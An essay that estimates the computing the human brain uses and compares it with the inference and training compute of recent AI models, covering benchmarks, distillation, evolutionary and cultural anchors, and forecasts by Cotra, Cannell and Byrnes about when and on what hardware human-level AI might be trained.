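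In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported getting 15 to 30 tokens a second from a laptop and a small desktop computer, and blamed their memory bandwidth. The desktop ran about 72% faster when a mechanism that takes less computing predicted several tokens ahead and the model checked them together, because the model then read its weights fewer times.

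The rule of two FLOP doesn't cover attention. In Qwen3.8 27B, 16 of the 64 layers compare each new token with every earlier one, using 24 sets of 256 numbers. Each of those numbers takes about four FLOP, two for the comparison and two to make use of the result:

16 × 24 × 256 × 4 ≈ 3.9e5 FLOP per earlier token

After a few thousand tokens, this is still negligible compared with the 5.4e10 FLOP that the parameters take. It equals that amount after about 137,000 tokens, and at the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens it brings the total to nearly three times that amount.

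The rule also fails for a model that uses its parameters more than once per token. Inkling 2 Mini is one such "looped" model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Thinking Machines released it in November 2026.

### The computing in a whole run

A job usually takes more than a short stream of text. Willison asked Qwen3.8 27B to write the code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. On its default setting the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and then 3,223 tokens of answer, which took 21 minutes:

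25,499 tokens × 5.4e10 = 1.4e15 FLOP

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would do that much computing in 1.4 seconds. With the reasoning turned off, the model used about a seventh as much computing but drew the bicycle's frame badly.

Agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line, use much more, because they read a lot of files and results as they go. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that an average task in its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, cost $3.53 and took 27.9 minutes. Those figures are enough to set a rough upper limit on the arithmetic. Alibaba charges $3 per million tokens that the model writes and $0.50 per million new tokens that it reads, though both take about the same number of FLOP. The most arithmetic that $3.53 could buy is therefore

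$3.53 ÷ $0.50 × 1 million ≈ 7 million tokens

7e6 × 5.4e10 ≈ 3.8e17 FLOP

Over 27.9 minutes, that averages 2.3e14 FLOP/s, about 85 times the rate for a single stream of text. The true figure is probably well below this, since some of the money pays for writing. Even if attention tripled the average, the total would stay under 1e15 FLOP/s. But the rate could still exceed what one RTX 4090 can manage, so a calculation based on a single stream can overstate how adequate a gaming card is.

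Running agents in teams multiplies the total again. The largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. At 50 tokens a second, one copy needs 9.5e12 FLOP/s, so about 105 copies working at once would need 1e15 FLOP/s.

Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish parameter counts, but speed gives a clue. Willison cites a rate of 74 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At that speed, a model would need nearly 7 trillion active parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest Qwen3.8, to use 1e15 FLOP/s on one stream of text. So a single copy of a leading model very probably runs on less than Carlsmith's figure, though a large team of copies may not.

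These models can do some expert work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Comparing such a discovery with a mathematician's effort would require counting the computing used in all the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

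Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. From these it wrote working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At Alibaba's price for reading, $1,000 buys 1.1e20 FLOP. At Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, a person uses 1.4e20 FLOP in a 40-hour work week. The comparison is very rough because Alibaba's price is for a different model, but it suggests that some skilled work already takes no more computing than a person would use in a week of work by Carlsmith's figure.

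### Models on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090, a gaming card then costing under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% in July 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

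A year later, Artificial Analysis measured Qwen3.8 27B at 90.5% on the same questions. Thirteen months earlier, xAI's Grok 4, the best model in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, had scored 87%. The small model also scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use that August (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). That was one point behind two open models, one with 753 billion parameters and the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion.

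The gap is wider on other tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule each time. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 42.4% for Qwen3.8 27B, 61.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92.5% for GPT-5.6, which was released a month earlier. The first two models were almost level on the index but 19 points apart on these puzzles, which call for less prior knowledge.

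By December 2026 Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests in its index with harder ones, and Qwen3.8 27B scored 20, still well above the median of 11 for open models of its size. It completed 79.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, but only 5.6% in version 4.1. The drop shows that there can still be a large gap in ability between models with equal scores on one year's tests. It doesn't measure how much the model was tuned to the older benchmark, because the new tasks are also harder.

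Small models may also know less. In Alibaba's own comparison, Qwen3.8 27B beat Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from February 2026, by 61.7% to 53.4% on one test of software engineering, though the scores came from different set-ups. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, Qwen lost by 30.8% to 40%. At two bits per parameter, 27 billion parameters can hold about 7 gigabytes, more than the 4 gigabytes Zheng and Meister estimate for a whole human life. If their figure is roughly right, the model probably doesn't fall short of a person for lack of storage space.

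Alibaba has since released Qwen4 35B A3B. Going by its name, it has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it would need only 3e11 FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens a second. Inkling 2 Mini also scored 20 on the newer index. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, but that figure covers open models of any size, including many far too big for a gaming card.

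### Training runs and a child's data

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for five models, beside the lifetime estimate of about 1e24 FLOP for a person growing up. The last column gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Multiple of 1e24 FLOP | Capabilities index |
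|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6e25 FLOP | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2e24 FLOP | 4 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8e24 FLOP | 6 | 148 |

Grok 4's training run is the largest among these estimates, but Epoch AI marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. There are no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which both came out in April 2026, so the largest runs by late 2026 may well be bigger than Grok 4's.

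More training compute doesn't reliably mean a better model. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the computing, if the estimates are right, and far higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of GPT-4's. Developers have clearly found ways to reach a given score with less computing, though some of the saving may come from training on earlier models' output. Qwen3-8B was trained with 1.7e24 FLOP, less than twice the lifetime estimate, and falls far short of a capable adult. So 1e24 FLOP isn't enough with any method now in public use, but the amount needed for a given ability has been falling quickly.

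The gap in data is much larger. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 24 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is about 240,000 times the roughly 100 million words a child hears by the early teens.

Children also learn by looking. At the 1e7 bits a second that Xie and Alanwar cite for a retina, someone who is awake 16 hours a day takes in

1e7 × 57,600 × 365 × 18 ≈ 3.8e15 bits by the age of 18

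At four characters a token and eight bits a character, 32 trillion tokens come to 1e15 bits. By this count, the child gets more data than the language model. But most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, and people who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so vision can't account for most of the difference.

Extra computing can make up for some missing data. In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words. The organisers of the 2024 round found a strong relationship between the FLOP an entry used in training and its average score.

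In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with no limit on computing. They used 200 million tokens, not much more than a child hears. They made the model larger and trained it on the same text several times, with a stronger penalty against memorising it. Then they trained several models separately and combined their predictions. They fitted a curve to the results to estimate how well this method would do as the size and number of models grew without limit. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match that estimate.

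They expect a similar reduction in data with larger datasets. If so, 32 trillion tokens could become about 6 trillion, which is still tens of thousands of times what a child hears. Their method also needed much more training compute. A person learns from little text and, on the lifetime estimate, with fairly little computing. No published training method comes close to doing both.

### Physical skill and unfamiliar environments

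Moravec's paradox predicts that machines will need the most computing for perception and movement, and robots are still behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says they struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars a notable exception. Models have improved quickly at the parts of physical work they can do from pictures. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture, which uses 60 photographs of three pieces under assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. But the test doesn't measure whether a machine can assemble the furniture. We therefore can't use the computing needed for text as an estimate of the computing needed for everything a brain does.

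Until recently, people were also much better at learning how an unfamiliar environment works. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a test of this called WorldTest. They built 43 small grid worlds in which coloured objects move and interact according to hidden rules. Some imitate video games, and others imitate things like growing plants. In the first phase, a player explores a world without any goal or score, and can reset it at any time. In the second, the player gets one of three tasks:

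- filling in a hidden part of the last picture in a sequence, by choosing from six options
- noticing when one of the world's rules changes
- reaching a given arrangement of objects by planning a series of moves

There are 129 tasks, three for each world. A player who has only memorised a way to win has no advantage, because there is nothing to win during exploration. This is close to what a test for a world model should do, since the player has to use the same knowledge to answer several different questions.

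Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models (three at first), including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on every type of task. Their combined score was 0.935 out of 1, according to the trade publication PPC Land. This is a high standard for the models to meet, because the researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem, while each model got one try. People also saw a moving picture, while the models read the grid as lists of colour names.

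How people explored may explain part of the gap. Resets and waiting to see what happened each made up about an eighth of people's different actions, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to check a guess. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

Warrier and colleagues also ranked the models by what they cost to run on each problem. Scores rose steadily with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18. They take this as a sign that more computing won't be enough. This is weak evidence, because the five models differ in much more than the computing they use. A better test would run one model with several amounts of computing.

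No later WorldTest scores seem to be public, but newer models have overtaken people on a similar test. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000 for the whole set of hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%.

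Astra's method is relevant to compact world models because the system wrote notes on a game's state and rules in a shorthand it had made up. One line gave the turn and the player's coordinates, direction and inventory. When Astra could carry forward only these notes, its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, so keeping more in memory improved the score and reduced the cost.

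Other programs build their model of the game as ordinary code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that writes a working copy of each game in Python, checks the copy against what it has seen and uses it to plan. The agent scored 99% on the public games for $400. Two months earlier, a team of six agents that also built a world model in code had scored 38.1% for $18,000, which is 45 times the cost. The comparison is imperfect because the programs may have used different language models and developers can study the public games in advance.

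These games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike real life. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a July test of AI models on a longer and messier game, *Earthborne Rangers*. One session of this obscure card-based game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models could take notes between sessions, but their scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 sessions. They kept choosing similar decks and losing cards to avoidable attacks.

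By the autumn this had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and sometimes matched the best person. The human comparison is based on only 13 people who completed the study. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives when it had ten sessions instead of two, while other leading models gained two or three.

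So a weakness that looked fundamental in the summer was mostly gone from the largest models by the end of the year, but smaller models still have it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. Developers have not disclosed the size of the systems that can quickly form a new world model, and nobody has shown this ability in a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

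Letting a weaker model run for longer doesn't close the gap either. ByteDance Seed, the research group of TikTok's parent company, let five models work for up to 12 hours on each of 134 real-world tasks for *EdgeBench* (2026). Average scores rose along a curve that flattens with time:

score after *t* hours = maximum ÷ (1 + (*m* ÷ *t*)^β)

Here *m* is the time a model takes to reach half its maximum, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. For Claude Opus 4.8 the maximum is 55, *m* is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, so going from six hours to twelve raises its score only from about 48 to 51. DeepSeek V4 Pro's curve levels off at 34. What a model learned in training seems to largely determine how much it can learn afterwards.

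### Small models with large teachers

A small model that performs well shows that its abilities fit in a small network. Its size is a much weaker guide to how much computing it took to create, because many small models learned from larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may copy text the teacher wrote, or write its own and learn how the teacher would have continued it. Alibaba used both methods for its smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distillation gave clearly better results for less training than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

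Epoch AI's list of models that fit on a gaming card includes an example of this effect. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, while a version that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1 model scored 62%. Both have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of computing per token, so you can't tell from the computing needed to run them that one was trained to imitate a larger model.

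The computing needed for learning is considerably higher when the teacher model is included. DeepSeek also distilled the May 2025 version of R1 into Qwen3-8B, which raised that model's score to 61%. Qwen3-8B took 1.7e24 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates 4e24 for R1, so the student required at least 5.7e24 FLOP in total, more than three times the figure for its own training. The same teacher can be used for many students, each needing little additional computing, but the teacher has to be trained first.

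Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on a small scale. They distilled their group of models into a single model an eighth of the size, which kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. The final model takes little computing to run, but they got it by first training a much larger system.

Developers also make small models better by training them for longer. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had used 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 study recommended for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. This makes sense for a company that expects heavy use, because it pays for the extra training once and saves on every token afterwards. But it means that small models are cheap to run partly because developers spend more on training them.

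If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8 27B on about 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-8B, training it took 5.8e24 FLOP. If the model also learned from the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, and that version saw as many tokens, training that version took another 2.1e25 FLOP. The total for Qwen3.8 27B, which runs on a laptop, would then be about 27 times the lifetime estimate.

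## How much computing did it take to find the human world model?

The lifetime estimate of 1e24 FLOP counts only the computing a person's brain does while they grow up. But a baby starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and then learns from people who already know a lot about the world. Any estimate of the computing it took to find the human world model therefore depends on how much of this history it includes.

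| Layer | Arithmetic | Learning cost | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds | 1e24 FLOP | One adult's knowledge, given an evolved brain and people to learn from |
| Culture | 1e11 lives × 1e24 FLOP | At most 1e35 FLOP | Languages, techniques and science |
| Evolution | 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds | About 1e41 FLOP | The design of the brain |

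### One lifetime

In a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing a person's brain does while growing up. She multiplied a billion seconds (about 32 years) by roughly Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed. Erdil did the same calculation with 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s and got 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. He assumes each synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second, but the brain's energy supply suggests an average of 0.1 to 1. With Byrnes's range of 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, the total is only 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP.

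Thirty years may also be too long. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that they didn't spend all of those years learning efficiently. Counting 15 years instead of 30 would halve the total, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain's speed.

These figures apply only to a system that learns the way a brain does. Erdil argues that leading AI systems already use at least as much computing as a person and far more data, so they would be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's. He concludes that the brain has better algorithms, at least for some tasks. Children inherit these algorithms through the genome, so they don't have to discover them.

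### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it can carry two bits:

3.1e9 × 2 = 6.2e9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, according to *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a set of rough forecasts about AI training. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low by a factor of two. It is about what one bit per base pair would give, but each pair holds two bits. The correction doesn't affect the argument, because the genome is far too small to describe every synapse in either case. A brain has around 1e14 synapses, and even one bit for each would take 16,000 times more space than the genome has. Identifying each synapse's partner from among 1e11 neurons would take about 37 bits per synapse, or some 460 terabytes.

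So the genome can't contain a list of an adult's synapses, a limit called the genome bottleneck. Erdil infers that the genome describes the brain's general architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that experience has to supply the rest. On this view, evolution is like designing a network and its training procedure, and childhood is like training the network.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave more weight to instinct in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth. Spiders can hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Zador argued that the genome encodes wiring rules that can build a working circuit with little or no experience. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested this idea with artificial networks, using a small network in place of the genome to generate the weights of a much larger one. This method could compress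 several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the large network could perform almost as well as a fully trained one before any training of its own. The tasks were simple, such as recognising handwritten digits. The experiment shows that short wiring rules can encode a skill, but it is weak evidence about how much of a human world model is innate.

The bottleneck argument is also incomplete, because the genome, though tiny compared with a list of synapses, is not tiny compared with what a person learns. Landauer put that at 125 megabytes, and Zheng and Meister at no more than about 4 gigabytes. In principle, the genome's 775 megabytes could hold a good part of a world model in compressed form. In practice there is much less room, because a lot of the genome seems to do nothing and the rest has to build an entire body. Erdil notes that people share a significant portion of their genome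 with plants, which have no nervous system.

The genome certainly carries some knowledge. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the example of instructions for which muscles to contract in order to vomit. One reader suggested that counting only the information in the genome leaves some out, since the cell and the womb may supply other parts of the design. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies that machinery too, so the limit on information still applies.

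### Evolution

Cotra's evolutionary figure covers the computing in every nervous system since the first ones appeared. Most animals with neurons are very small, so she took something like a roundworm as typical, at about 1e4 FLOP/s, and assumed that about 1e21 were alive at any time:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

This is as much as 1e17 human lifetimes of computing. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* estimates that several decades from now, a national project on the scale of Apollo could afford at most 1e34 FLOP, which is ten million times less.

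The figure of 1e41 FLOP may be much higher than the search required. Most of those worms lived on other branches of the tree of life and contributed nothing to the human brain. Natural selection is also slow. Erdil mentions that even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria in a laboratory, can take hundreds of generations to become common. But the figure leaves out the bodies and surroundings that tested those brains, which a computer repeating the process would also have to simulate. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. The fact that it happened here therefore doesn't show that 1e41 FLOP would usually be enough.

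A small result can take a lot of computing to find, so the human genome's size of 775 megabytes doesn't mean it took little computing to find. A 20-digit password fits on a scrap of paper, for example, but a computer trying a billion combinations a second could need more than 3,000 years to guess it. Evolution did far better than blind guessing because it could keep each small improvement and build on it. Even so, Cotra's figure works out to 1.6e31 FLOP for every bit of the genome, or 16 million lifetimes per bit.

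There is reason to expect a long evolutionary search to produce a compact brain. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* points out that every extra neuron uses energy and adds weight, but no animal is worse off because its brain took a long time to evolve. Evolution could therefore search almost without limit for a brain that takes less to run. It is unclear how much smaller this made the brain. The scaling laws of 2020, which predict a network's errors from its size and its data, imply that a network trained with a sensible amount of computing needs only 2 to 2.25 times as many parameters as one trained without limit to do equally well. But those laws assume a fixed design, and evolution could change the brain's design.

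### Culture

Roughly 1e11 people have ever been born. If each had used 1e24 FLOP, the total would be 1e35, but many died as children, so this is an upper bound. Most of the computing also had nothing to do with discovery. People spent it on walking, eating, sleeping, working and looking after one another, and each generation had to relearn what the last one knew. For comparison, suppose that ten million people had each done research for 40 years, at 2,000 hours a year:

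1e7 people × 40 years × 7.2e6 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 3e30 FLOP

This is about 35,000 times below the upper bound, but still three million lifetimes. The true figure for discovery is probably higher, because people discovered a great deal during ordinary work. Farming, for example, grew out of techniques hunter-gatherers already used to gather plants more effectively, according to one of Byrnes's readers, who cited the anthropologist James C. Scott. The reader was responding to Byrnes's inclusion of farming among inventions with no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

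Cannell thinks people outdo other animals because of culture rather than a special brain design. He regards the human brain as an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer. Once our ancestors could pass on inventions reliably, each person could learn from the experience of everyone before them. He estimates that a person takes in about 1e16 bits through the senses by age 30, but that an educated person also absorbs a highly compressed version of some 1e27 bits of other people's experience. If he is right, 1e24 FLOP is enough to produce a scientist only in a society that already has science.

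Language models get the same inheritance when they train on human writing. Their training FLOP counts leave out the computing it took people to work out what to write.

### How forecasters used the numbers

Cotra used the lifetime and evolutionary figures as two of several "anchors", or starting points for guessing how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, which quotes her report, she multiplied the lifetime figure by a factor centred on 1,000, which gave a median of about 1e27 FLOP. She still gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

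One of her reasons was that it seemed to need a surprisingly small network, using perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP for each second of experience, which would make engineers' designs much more efficient than the brain. Many AI systems were also training on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She drew on a comparison of human products with natural ones, which found that the human products tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Finally, 1e24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Companies could have afforded that, or even 100 times as much, but nobody had produced a transformative system.

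Byrnes's answer assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from those of today's networks and that nobody has worked it out yet. If so, the data current networks need is irrelevant, and no company could have used the algorithm in 2019 at any price. He also thinks the comparison with manufactured products counts the same inefficiency twice. A computer that does 1e15 FLOP/s at 5e9 FLOP per joule needs 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply this by another 1,000 on the grounds that human products are generally less efficient than natural ones.

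Byrnes's own factor is well below one, because a program can take shortcuts. He imagines 30 neurons that keep a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. A program could replace them with one line that calculates a sine.

Byrnes is right about the double counting as far as hardware goes. But Cotra's factor also allows for the learning algorithms people design being worse than the brain's, which Byrnes rules out by assumption. He wrote that he didn't exactly believe his assumptions. He concluded only that, if they hold, training for under $10 million is plausible, meaning more than about 25% likely.

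As of late 2026, 1e24 FLOP isn't enough for any public training method, but with Cotra's factor of 1,000 the lifetime anchor looks more plausible than its 5% weight suggested. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5e26 FLOP, half her adjusted median of 1e27, and models of its generation and the next do expert work in mathematics and programming. None of them needed close to 1e41 FLOP. But they learned from human writing, so they started with much of what evolution and culture had already found, and we can't infer from them how much computing a search from nothing would take.

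Cannell proposed a simpler model in 2022. He held that the capabilities of well-designed brains and networks depend mainly on the computing they use while learning:

P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations per cycle, T is the number of cycles, and P is what he calls cumulative optimisation power. He put P at 1e11 for a roundworm, 1e17 for a honey bee, 2e21 for a cat, 2e22 for a raven, 3e23 for GPT-3 and 1e25 for a person. The human figure is ten times the usual lifetime estimate because he treats the brain's sparse activity as equivalent to about 1e16 FLOP/s of dense arithmetic on a chip. He extended the trend in training runs to predict that AI would become roughly as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

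GPT-4 passed 1e25 FLOP in 2023 without becoming as capable as a person, and Grok 4 used 50 times Cannell's figure for a human. These results are consistent with his claim, because he treated P as a limit on what a system can do and expected a delay between the first runs of that size and success. His table even includes Ethereum mining, which used about 5e28 operations but involved no learning. The period he named has only just begun, and progress so far fits his prediction fairly well.

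The model is a poor way to rank systems, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores far above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index with a fifth of the training compute. The model also relies on brains and artificial networks learning in broadly similar ways. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes named several researchers, including Jeff Hawkins and Josh Tenenbaum, who he was fairly sure would reject one version of this idea.

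Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, counts better methods separately. It links the share of economic tasks that AI can do to the computing used for training and for running it, an approach Epoch AI says it took partly from Moravec and Cotra. The unit is "effective compute", which means FLOP multiplied by a factor for improvements in software. Studies that Epoch AI cites found that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work for longer:

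effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in running compute)^(1/*m*)

with *m* between about 1 and 2. If *m* is 2, using 100 times as much computing on each task is as good as a training run ten times larger. Epoch AI expects this to work over a few orders of magnitude at most. Beyond that, only more training helps.

Users of *GATE* choose how much computing full automation would need, so no single date can prove it wrong. Separating software from raw computing now looks like a good decision, since Kimi K2.5's apparent ninetyfold saving over Grok 4 came within six months, much faster than halving every 9 months. GATE's limit on the gains from running a model for longer also fits EdgeBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores levelled off far below those of Claude Opus 4.8. But GATE leaves out the supply of data, which is where machines differ most from people.

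### Training on one gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes went well below the lifetime estimate. He guessed that a human-level AI would need about one consumer gaming card, "not just for inference, but even for training from scratch". Elsewhere in the essay he says that training would take 1,000 times less computing than developers were using for language models in 2022. He takes 2e25 FLOP as the figure for GPT-4, so this comes to 2e22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the lifetime estimate. On an RTX 4090 it would take

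2e22 ÷ 8.3e13 = 2.4e8 seconds ≈ 7.6 years

Byrnes thinks training an AI on a single card might take "many months". At his ceiling of 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain, however, 20 years of growing up take 6e22 FLOP, which would take the card 24 years. His estimates for the brain also suggest a possible saving. If a program can run the brain's algorithm with 100 times less computing than its neurons seem to use, the total falls to 6e20 FLOP and the card finishes in about three months. His forecast of training an AI in months needs that unexplained factor of 100 or a similar saving, though his forecast of running one on a single card could hold without it.

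In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips). At about 1e15 FLOP/s each, they would do 2e22 FLOP in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he predicts.

The forecast assumes there is what Byrnes calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units whose connections start out random. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, without modification, allowed people to invent science, computers and rockets. Byrnes also mentions the children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created their own sign language. He doesn't claim that anyone knows the algorithm. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six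 or so layers do.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes had already compared the computing needed for learning with the computing needed for running. Bringing up a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes had no great explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms are different. He mentioned a theory that a human-sized brain could usefully keep learning for millions of years if people lived that long, but he doubted that this was most of the answer.

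Published models have ratios between these two, about 140,000 for LLaMA-3 70B and 340,000 for Qwen3-8B, if they generate ten tokens a second continuously.

Part of the gap exists because a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, while every engineer has to grow up separately. This gives the company good reason to use a lot of compute for training, regardless of how well machines learn. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out the best way to divide compute between training a model and running it. If ten times more training compute lets the model run on 100 times less, the developer should use two-thirds of the total for training and one-third for running. The two totals are then similar, and the ratio of training compute to the compute for running a single copy is enormous only because there are so many copies.

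### Who could build such a system

If the ratio is 20 and a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, people can also train one on hardware that nobody can trace. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing where the large data centres are and what they are running would then help governments only slightly.

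He expects the discovery to come from researchers who work with toy models and publish their results online, and he thinks regulation of that work is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Campaigns against language models may help these researchers, since they can present their work as the safer alternative. He expects no more than 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, which would leave little time to react.

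Byrnes isn't sure the ratio matters much for policy, even if it is several hundred million. He expects trained weights to leak, and adapting a leaked system to a new purpose takes far less computing than training one.

### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a new method would work badly before it worked well, and would first succeed on very large computers. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and removing that inefficiency would take a while. He expected someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing than 32 H100s would build superintelligence first, and would go from an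 unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

Byrnes agreed that brain-like AI will work worse before it works better, but he thinks nobody will pay attention until it can do things that language models can't, and that by then it will be nearly finished. He expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient while it is still a toy. In July 2026 he added that the story of a long series of efficiency gains in language models is partly misleading. He said the real gains come from features a brain-like system wouldn't share, such as the models' reliance on data and computing.

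Later events fit Greenblatt's expectation about large computers, because the first systems to learn unfamiliar games well were big and expensive. But these systems are all language models, and Byrnes's forecast concerns a different kind of AI, which he thought was probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes explained how a simple idea could stay hidden for so long by comparing it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had sought a proof since 1859, and AI helped to find one in November 2026. Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the brain's algorithm by themselves, but if they do, the search will also have depended on their training. Finding an algorithm that learns on one gaming card could then have taken more than 1e26 FLOP.

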